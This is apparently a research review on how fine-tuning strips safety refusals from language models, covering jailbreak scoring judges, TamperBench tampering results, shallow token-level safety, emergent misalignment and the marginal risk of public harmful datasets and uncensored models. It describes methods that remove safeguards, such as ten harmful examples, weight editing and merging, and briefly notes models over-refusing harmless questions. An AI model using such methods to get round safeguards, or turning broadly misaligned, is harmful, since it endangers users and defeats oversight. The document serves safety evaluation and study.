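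### Judging the answers

The invented example produces 900 answers, and a thorough study produces many thousands. People can't read them all, so researchers use an automated judge. The crudest judge searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as harmful.

Measurements of a model's refusals can be badly wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one type of jailbreak with two judges. Its success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching, but 2.7% under a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers examined 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. They rightly add that a disagreement between two judges doesn't prove which one is wrong. People have to label some of the answers to establish that.

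Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models gave to jailbreaks, and took the median rating for each answer. Compared with these medians, on a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, and the researchers' own judge overstated it by 0.01.

Their judge is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. These two ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and the StrongREJECT score is:

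$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An answer that is very specific (5, rescaled to 1) but only moderately convincing (3, rescaled to 0.5) scores 0.75. If the model complies but its answer is nonsense, the answer also scores 0. With 313 requests, a model's average score is accurate to within about 0.05 in the worst case, at 90% confidence.

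Models that behave quite differently can have the same average score. A model scores 0.5 if it answers half the requests perfectly and refuses the rest, but also if it gives half-useful answers to all of them. A good paper therefore reports the refusal rate separately. It also checks the judge on a sample of the answers collected for that paper, since a judge that agreed with people about jailbreaks in 2024 may do worse on the output of a newly fine-tuned model. The judge may also do worse when researchers run its instructions on a different language model, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

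### Testing capability as well

Heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so much that it stops refusing and also stops making sense, so measuring refusals properly requires a test of general capability too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from biology to philosophy. When they looked for the most harmful fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B without regard to capability, they got one whose score had dropped from 59% to 18%. Guessing among the ten options would give about 10%, so such a model would be of little use to anyone.

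A model can also look safe because it lacks capability. Hossain and colleagues tampered with two Qwen models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, that their developer had not safety-trained. Both refused about as often, but the smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers, so its average StrongREJECT score was lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.84.

Fraser and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything will pass any test of harmful requests. Researchers can guard against this by including harmless requests that sound dangerous in the test. These requests also show whether a safety dataset has taught a model to refuse every question about drugs.

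### What 100 examples did in 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports an early measurement with most of these features. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests and their harmful answers, taken from a public collection of red-teaming conversations. They then tested the model on 330 other requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5. People checked a sample of GPT-4's ratings.

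After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, the same kind of training raised it from 0.3% to 80.0%. None of the test requests came from the training data, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general, not just memorised 100 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 88.8% after only ten examples, so even a tiny harmful dataset can remove most of a model's refusals.

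Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened both models' refusals. The researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmful examples raised the rate by 90 points and the harmless datasets raised it by 26 and 19. Subtracting as in the invented example gives an estimate of 64 to 71 points due to the harmful content. The estimate is rough because the harmless datasets were far larger than the harmful one and each experiment had its own system prompt and training procedure. But no plausible correction for these differences would eliminate the gap.

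The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are a poor guide to companies' fine-tuning services today. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a newer model, GPT-4o mini, on the same two harmless datasets, and it answered fewer harmful requests than before. They concluded that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, which means that an outsider who uses such a service measures the combined effect of the data and the company's safeguards. Partway through the study, OpenAI also warned the researchers that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the 440 test requests, and they had to finish without those ten. The effect of data is much easier to measure on open-weight models, where researchers control the whole procedure.

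### TamperBench

In TamperBench, the broadest recent comparison of open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters under nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one leaves the weights unchanged but interferes with the model's internal calculations while it runs. The researchers tried dozens of variants for nearly every pairing of model and tampering method. They discarded those that lowered the model's score on the capability test by more than 10% and reported the most harmful of the rest.

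Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, and they did little better. The most resistant of the five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it was a much weaker model even before anyone tampered with it. It scored about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the undefended version. (Part of this gap was a matter of form, because the model often left out the letter of its chosen answer. When the researchers graded its answers more leniently, it still scored only 24%.)

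Averaged across the malicious kinds of tampering, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only about 10% of the harmful requests, and its answers rated 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Those ratings rescale to about 0.96 and 0.94, which average 0.95. Multiplied by the 0.9 of requests that the model didn't refuse, the score should be roughly 0.85, which is the average that Hossain and colleagues report.

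Fine-tuning on harmless text gave this model an average score of 0.35. The gap between 0.35 and 0.85 is TamperBench's closest equivalent to the 62 points in the invented example. It is better evidence than the 2023 study in one respect, because the harmless and harmful datasets were the same size. However, the harmless text came from books, while the harmful examples were requests with answers, so some of the gap may come from training on answers, whether or not they were harmful.

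These scores are worst cases, and not all of the harm in them comes from tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, one of the highest scores, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering. Choosing the highest of dozens of scores also favours results that are high by chance, so the reported values are probably a little too high. The limit on capability loss is also imprecise, because the researchers measured it with 560 exam questions. For a model that gets 45% right, this gives a margin of error of about 4 points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss allowed. Asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces this error, but some variants will still have been wrongly judged to be within or over the limit.

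None of this changes the main finding that a determined person can remove most of the refusals from any of these models. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, so greater size doesn't seem to help. But TamperBench compares models by varying the training while using much the same harmful data throughout. Comparing corpora would require keeping the model and the training fixed and varying the data. The worst case is also less informative than the typical result for a small business that fine-tunes a model once, with ordinary settings, on a file it hasn't inspected.

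Existing data can also push a model to 0.85, so a new corpus that does so is not unusually dangerous by this standard. To test whether a new corpus is worse than data that is already available, researchers should fine-tune another copy of the model on a comparable public corpus and report both results.

### Between before and after

Most studies test a model only before and after fine-tuning. Two models can reach the same final score even if one loses its refusals almost at once and the other only after long training. An attacker would have to train the second model for longer, and a careless user would have more chance of stopping in time.

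*TamperTest* presents a framework that tracks a model's safety and general capabilities throughout fine-tuning. It summarises the result in a single number, the tamper resistance integral, which is meant to allow fair comparison between models. An integral adds up a quantity over a range, so a model that stays safe for most of the training would presumably score better than one that fails immediately. However, two quite different curves can have the same integral, so it helps to see the curve as well.

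When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it became slightly safer at first, but with more training it became slightly less safe than the original. Whether this data appears to improve or reduce safety therefore depends on how long the model is trained before testing.

### How much results vary between runs

Fine-tuning involves chance. For example, a program typically shuffles the training examples, and a number called the random seed determines their order. Researchers can repeat a run and change only the seed. Fraser and colleagues did this five times for each combination of two models and two harmless datasets. Every run made the model more harmful, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from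 the testing, because the models also chose their words partly at random.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the ranking of two defences depended on the random seed. One defence had a harmful score (lower is better) of 15.74 with the first seed, but 44.35 and 36.91 with two others. The paper's own method scored between 24 and 28 with all three. The main results used only the first seed, so they showed the paper's method losing. The researchers repeated just the two comparisons that their method had lost, so its wins could also depend on the seed.

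*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found less variation than other studies. It compared two random seeds for each of three training methods, and the rate of harmful answers never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points between seeds. The rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Two seeds are too few to establish that a method is stable, but the result suggests that the larger differences in other studies are not inevitable.

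Testing a single finished model twice can also give different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that asking a model each question only once puts 7.6% of questions in the wrong group, safe or unsafe. Researchers can reduce the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word. Even then, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed from one test to the next, because of tiny differences in how the computer did the calculation. Most of these changes cancelled out, so they matter much less for a model's overall rate than for a claim about a particular request.

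Variation between runs matters more when the effect is small. In the invented example, the corpus raised the rate of harmful answers by 62 points, so a 9-point difference between runs would not change the conclusion. But suppose the makers then filter the corpus, and a new copy of the model trained on it answers 64% of the requests harmfully instead of 70%. With one run of each version, they can't tell whether the filter helped or the difference was due to chance. They would need several runs of both, as would anyone trying to rank two similar corpora or two defences.

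Several runs on one model do not show how other models would respond. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models with safety data and measured how often jailbreaks got past their refusals. The order of the examples in the safety training accounted for about 19% of the variance between models. Most of the rest came from the pretraining corpus and from chance during pretraining. The models had only a billion parameters and the study was about jailbreaks, so the percentages may not apply to harmful fine-tuning. But models trained in nearly the same way differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks, so a harmful dataset should be tested on more than one model.

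### What the scores leave out

Different tests of harmfulness agree only partly. Hossain and colleagues compared how much tampering changed several tests' scores across 48 combinations of models and kinds of tampering. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the combinations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. StrongREJECT had a correlation of 0.71 with one test, 0.66 with another and only 0.54 with the test from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing the 91.8% from that study with a StrongREJECT score of 0.85 therefore doesn't show which model is worse.

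Even two versions of the same judge can score a model differently. Souly and colleagues also made a small judge that researchers can run on their own computers. It gave the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.76, compared with 0.85 from the larger judge. The two judges ranked models by harmfulness in mostly the same order, but their scores differed. The threshold of 0.74 in TamperBench is therefore meaningful only for the judge that produced it.

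The judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct, so a confident, detailed answer can score highly and still be wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got less than half of the exam questions right, yet after the model was tampered with, the judge rated its answers to harmful requests close to the maximum for being convincing. The exam is hard and the requests are fairly easy, so these results don't conflict, but the ratings don't establish that the answers would work.

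The requests also don't test whether a model adds to what a criminal could find without it. Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A model that answers all of them has lost its refusals, but its answers may contain nothing that a search engine wouldn't have turned up.

A model can be counted as complying with a harmful request even when its answer is harmless. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for political insults to use on a relative. One produced a string of abuse, and the other offered a bland remark about the economy. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request, but an automated rating of how abusive the text was gave the first 0.90 out of 1 and the second 0.04.

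An assessor therefore has to choose measures that suit the corpus. For threats or abusive sexual writing, the compliance rate and a rating of how abusive the answers are cover most of what matters. For a corpus about making drugs, the assessor needs to test the model's specialist knowledge before and after training and have a chemist check some of the answers. A general exam can't replace the specialist test. In TamperBench, when the general exam score dropped by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, mathematics and coding usually dropped too, but scores on a test of laboratory biology were unrelated to the exam score.

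## Why a small amount of data can change so much

In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and fine-tuning on ordinary harmless instructions removed some of them. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be right. Depending on the explanation, someone judging a dataset would check how its answers begin, how closely it resembles the model's safety data, or what sort of author its text suggests.

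### The first words of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. On a test of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, a refusal follows naturally, so the rest of the answer needs little training.

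The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can therefore complete a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can enable a model to pass ordinary tests just by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

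A little probability shows why this protection is thin. The chance that a model gives a particular harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of everything after it:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001, but doesn't change the probability that it continues the answer once started. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but later training only has to restore the first probability to make it as likely as before.

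Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, along harmful answers, and found that the two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most. The training loss helps to explain this. Each token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7 and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. A safety-trained model gives compliant openings a very low probability, so training corrects those tokens most strongly. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a handful of weight updates.

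Safety training affects little beyond the opening of a model's answer. One reason, Qi and colleagues point out, is that people who write example refusals don't write answers that start to comply and then break off. When developers instead reward a model for its own answers, it soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal, so the training can almost never penalise what would follow a compliant opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related account, attributing the shallow effect to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

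The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues limited the supposed cause. They repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens of the model's answers and a weak one for changing the rest. Training on the 100 harmful examples then produced a harmful rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Training on SAMSum, a harmless collection of chat conversations with summaries, produced 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as without the penalties. Most of the loss of refusals evidently depends on the opening. Later parts of the answers may have changed too, but this would be hard to detect when an answer still opened with a refusal.

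Safety training does not have to be this shallow. *FalseReject* (2025) repeated the token-by-token comparison on models from three families, each trained on safety data whose answers include reasoning about the request. These models still differed clearly from their base versions after the fifth token, and by more than the developers' own safety-trained versions did.

### Forgetting, and the return to pretraining

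Another explanation is catastrophic forgetting, which can affect any trained skill. When a model learns a new task, the updates can disturb weights that an older task relied on. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the older task and a customer's data as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning only reduces errors on the customer's data, so nothing in the procedure preserves refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues that fits this account, in which a model lost more safety when it was trained on another task after safety training than when it was trained on that task before.

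This also helps explain why a small Llama model kept nearly all its refusals when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers it had written itself. The model was already likely to give such answers, so learning them required little change.

If a model forgets its safety training, what does it do instead? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it returns towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Their theory relies on the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it: a model that predicts a dataset well can also encode it in fewer bits. If a small new dataset disturbs the model, they derive that its fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

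$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{safety}}| \times \Delta_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how far the model has moved away from that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining corpus were 10,000 times the size of the safety data, the disturbance would move the model 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining corpus.

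That number shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The theorem treats all the data as one mixture, whereas in practice the fine-tuning data comes last. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues list this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the models were approaching an earlier state. The initial fall was steeper for larger models, models with more pretraining, and models trained on more safe examples. The models trained on more safe examples also ended up less safe than the others. Starting out safer might explain their steeper fall, but not why they ended up less safe.

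Another test used versions of a model saved at several points during fine-tuning. Each version was trained to imitate the answers of another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, though (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the earlier version's answers may just have been easier to predict.

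### Similarity between safety data and later data

Both explanations so far concern the later training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at the earlier safety data. They suspected that safety training is less durable when its examples closely resemble the data a customer later uses for fine-tuning.

Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own models. They taught the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B to follow instructions. For safety training they used 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used a model without safety training to convert each example into a list of numbers, then compared these lists to measure how similar each safety example was to the data they would later use for fine-tuning. They trained some models on the most similar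 safety examples, some on the least similar and some on a random selection, with an equal number of examples for each. Then they fine-tuned every model on the later data and counted harmful answers.

The table shows rates of harmful answers in percent, from the submitted version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

| Model and later training | No safety data | All 7,774 examples | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 least similar |
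|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before later training | 63.3 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 75.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 55.3 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 55.7 | 29.7 | 39.0 | 35.7 |
| 13B, before later training | 71.0 | 9.0 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| 13B, 100 harmful examples | 82.3 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 49.7 | 38.0 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 85.0 | 53.3 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

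Hsiung and colleagues report that low similarity reduced the harmful rate by up to 10.33 percentage points, which matches the gap for SAMSum on the larger model, though their results also include a gap of 11.7 points from a comparison with 1,000 safety examples. Most of the gaps are much smaller. With around 300 test requests, a difference of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. Still, the least similar data gave the safer model in 15 of the 16 comparisons without extra defences, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone. The exception is the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples and harmful later data.

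Perhaps half of the 10.33-point gap existed before the later training. At that stage, the larger models with the most similar safety data already gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar data. The estimate is rough because these figures are averages over several later datasets and can't be subtracted exactly.

The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on similar examples fits them too narrowly, and that later updates overwrite the features its refusals depend on. They did not test this directly, and a different way of measuring similarity might rank the examples differently.

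The paper draws two conclusions for developers. A company that offers fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data behind several of its models, then use the model whose safety data is least similar. Companies should also keep safety data confidential, because someone who has it could deliberately imitate it. The first proposal takes little enough effort to be worth trying. The second would prevent outsiders from examining how companies train their models, which is a large loss for an effect that is usually a few points.

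The table also supports using more safety data. In every row, the models trained on all 7,774 examples were safer than those trained on the 5,000 least similar, so discarding about a third of the data to reduce similarity would have made these models less safe. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safe training ended up less safe. The two teams used different models, amounts of data and scoring methods, and neither result settles whether more safety data makes models safer.

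The column for models without safety data helps to separate forgetting from new learning. The smaller of these models had no safety training to forget, but the 100 harmful examples still raised its harmful rate from 63.3% to 75.3%, so they taught it to comply. Harmful data therefore seems to teach compliance as well as cause forgetting. Harmless data seems to cause only partial forgetting. With SAMSum, the smaller model that had all the safety data reached a harmful rate of 29.7%, compared with 55.7% for the one that had none.

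### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful responses to innocent prompts unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals, which lead a model to help people who ask for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment may also harm people who ask for something ordinary.

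*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts Betley and colleagues' most informative experiment, in which they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flaws therefore can't be the whole cause. The new context changed the apparent intention behind them, because a teacher who shows students a weakness is doing something quite different from a programmer who slips one into a customer's software.

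*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites two 2025 studies, by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, that reproduced the effect across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that train only a tiny number of additional parameters. The paper also notes that nobody has settled why such narrow data has such broad effects.

One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to write like many sorts of people, and that training on bad answers makes it write like the sort of person who would give them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by examining a model's internal calculations before any harmful training. It found a small set of patterns common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not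 been trained on bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4% at the highest strength. This is good causal evidence for the models in question, because the researchers could both prevent the effect and create it. The percentages mean less, since reported rates depend heavily on the test questions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs of the later behaviour in the original model. After narrow fine-tuning, the model was more misaligned on some questions than on others. The original model's internal state when it read a question helped to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be.

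*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments did produce emergent misalignment, but the result was highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They suspect that some reported cases reflect quirks of datasets and tests more than a stable change in the model. Their results don't refute the persona explanation, but anyone who claims that a particular corpus causes emergent misalignment should show that the effect persists after small changes to the data.

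Not every harmful dataset changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two collections of harmful requests with compliant answers. Jailbreaks worked much more often on the resulting models, but tests of traits such as toxicity, honesty and gender bias showed little change.

### Whether subject matter alone does the damage

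The evidence so far suggests that a model's refusals depend more on how its training text treats a subject than on the subject itself, which is what people usually object to in a corpus. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on thousands of harmful prompts paired with safe responses made the models much less likely to give harmful answers.

Pandey and colleagues came closest to comparing datasets on different subjects. Besides the two harmful collections, they used Alpaca and question-and-answer datasets about cybersecurity, law and electrical engineering. The cybersecurity set describes malicious software, but its sample answer gives advice on defence. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak on every model.

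On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model and 21.7% after training on either the cybersecurity or the legal data. Training on the two harmful collections raised the rate to 42.5% and 61.7%. The small increase after the cybersecurity data might be due to chance, since the scores seem to be based on 80 prompts per jailbreak and 2.9 points is about seven answers in 240. Even if the increase is real, the legal data had the same effect, so it is hard to attribute it to the subject of hacking.

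These datasets differed in size as well as content. The cybersecurity and legal sets had about 500 examples each, while the harmful collections had almost 5,000. Size can't fully explain the results, because Alpaca had 52,002 examples and raised the rate only to 20.4%. But a cybersecurity set of 5,000 examples might have raised the rate more than one of 476. Pandey and colleagues also found that datasets with more toxic wording tended to produce more vulnerable models, with a correlation of about 0.7. That correlation is based on only six datasets, two of them made up of compliance with harmful requests, so it can't separate the effect of toxic wording from the effect of compliance.

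A more useful test for makers of sexual, violent or drug-related datasets would compare training on documents with training on conversations. Researchers could fine-tune separate copies of one model on crime novels, on news reports about drugs, on conversations in which an assistant helps someone make drugs, and on harmless texts of the same length and form. A limited search of the literature found no controlled test of this kind, and therefore no direct evidence that explicit fiction weakens refusals as much as harmful answers do, or that it is harmless.

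The explanations above allow some guesses. A novel shouldn't directly teach a model to open its replies with "Sure", because it contains no assistant who does so. It could still cause forgetting, as the harmless text from books seems to have done in TamperBench. If the persona explanation is right, the author's apparent attitude would also matter, and a story that condemns its murderer might have a different effect from one that invites readers to copy him.

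There is some evidence that training can tie a model's refusals to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests with answers that explained what was wrong. One version added an explicit refusal only to the answers for the 51 or so requests that contained the word "drug". The model then complied less often with harmless questions that contained "drug", while its responses to other questions barely changed. The same happened with "kill", "steal", "shoot" and "money". The experiment measured excessive refusal, not the loss of refusals. But if training can tie refusals to the word "drug", training on a large corpus that uses the word in harmless ways might weaken that link, reducing both unnecessary refusals and appropriate ones.

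### Unsafe images in pretraining

For images, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the training data in *No Safe Dose*, training the same image generator from scratch on corpora with different proportions of unsafe images. The generator had no refusal behaviour to begin with, so the results concern what a model learns to produce, not how later training weakens its safety behaviour.

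Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content, and an automated classifier judged the results. With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The rate rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, to 25.5% at 5% and to 26.4% at 9.6%. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed the same general pattern. For ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe whatever the training data.

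The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a corpus of 8 million images and 26.2% in a corpus of 1 million. When the researchers held the proportion at 1.2% and cut the corpus from 8 million to 1 million images, the rate hardly changed, though it rose to 23.5% with a corpus of only 100,000. When they trained a model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images, using each image twice as often, the rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. For someone assessing a harmful image collection, the size of the corpus a developer would mix it into therefore matters as well as the collection's own size.

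A category's share of the unsafe images did not predict its effect. The table compares the model trained on no unsafe images with the one trained on 1.2%.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs at 0% | Unsafe outputs at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Violence, harm or cruelty | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
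| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Weapons and substance abuse made up more than a third of the unsafe images but contributed only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise, while nudity contributed 1.8. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to depict visually specific things such as nudity, whereas hate or humiliation depends more on context. This doesn't fully explain the result for weapons, since guns are visually specific too. Perhaps the model can learn what guns look like from pictures that the classifier labels safe. The scheme puts drugs and weapons in the same category, so the study can't isolate the effect of drug-related images.

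Removing every training image that any of the four classifiers had flagged only lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 13.6%, which left most of them in place. The researchers think the model can assemble unsafe pictures from parts that are harmless on their own.

The 16.6% figure for the model trained without unsafe images also varies. Across five training runs and five rounds of image generation, it ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with an average of 21.8% for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images. (In the table behind these averages, the first row and first column are identical for both models, so some entries may be copying errors.) The difference between the 0% and 9.6% models is too large for this variation to explain, but a single run would be weak evidence of a difference between the 0% and 1.2% models.

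Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, for the cleanest model and by 4.4 to 6.0 points for the other models trained on about 8 million images, so careful filtering still helped, but less than before. This resembles the effect of benign fine-tuning on language models, though the cause is probably different. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models' pictures more realistic, and that the classifier therefore recognised unsafe content in them more often.

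## How much public availability adds to the risk

A corpus can remove most of a model's refusals in an experiment and still make little difference to the world, because the people who would misuse it may have other ways to get the same result. Marginal risk measures that difference. For a public corpus, it is the risk while the corpus is available minus the risk that would remain without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

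Experiments with fine-tuned models help to estimate $R_{\text{with}}$, but $R_{\text{without}}$ depends on what people would do without the corpus. An assessor who ignores $R_{\text{without}}$ assumes that everyone who used the corpus would otherwise have given up.

### Who would give up

Suppose a platform withdraws a corpus of conversations in which an assistant helps with violent and drug-related requests. A small business that would have added the corpus to its training data without reading it can no longer make that mistake. It never wanted harmful answers, so it won't look for a replacement. A hobbyist who wants a chatbot that will say anything may search for an hour, then find something else or lose interest. Someone planning an attack will keep searching, and probably never needed to train a model, because other people have already published models altered to refuse less.

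Withdrawing a dataset therefore works best against idle curiosity and accidents, which Huang and colleagues think are more common than deliberate uploads. But a clear warning label would prevent many of the same accidents while keeping the data available.

### Substitutes for harmful data

The best evidence on substitutes comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which traced the links between models and datasets on Hugging Face up to July 2025. The researchers labelled about 2,600 models and datasets from their descriptions, then trained a program to classify the rest by description and ancestry. Out of 17,104 candidates, the program picked 11,598 "uncensored" models, meaning models without working safeguards. It also picked 398 datasets with harmful content.

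The simplest substitute for a withdrawn dataset is an existing copy, since a platform that deletes a dataset can't delete it from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Nobody seems to have counted the copies of harmful datasets, but Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were also on at least one of five other platforms. They also found 28 harmful datasets built from older harmful ones, so the contents of a withdrawn dataset may remain available under another name.

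People can also weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data instead of harmful data, though less effectively. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, weakened its refusals much less than training it on 100 harmful examples did. Lin and colleagues traced 183 models to collections of ordinary conversations that contain no refusals, and 454 to datasets with harmful content.

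People can also have a model write the harmful text. According to their descriptions, language models generated 55 of the 398 harmful datasets, and 11 of these came from uncensored models. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, so a person could even write a small set by hand.

Weight editing needs no harmful answers. Lin and colleagues compared it with other methods by giving 55 harmful requests to about a dozen models altered by each method, and to the original models. The table shows how often the models answered without a refusal phrase, and how harmful GPT-4o rated the altered models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Merging combines the parameters of several models, and compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper computers.

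| Method | Models found | Answered, starting models | Answered, altered models | Harm rating, altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% | 4.43 |
| Weight editing | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% | 4.32 |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% | 4.03 |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% | 4.39 |

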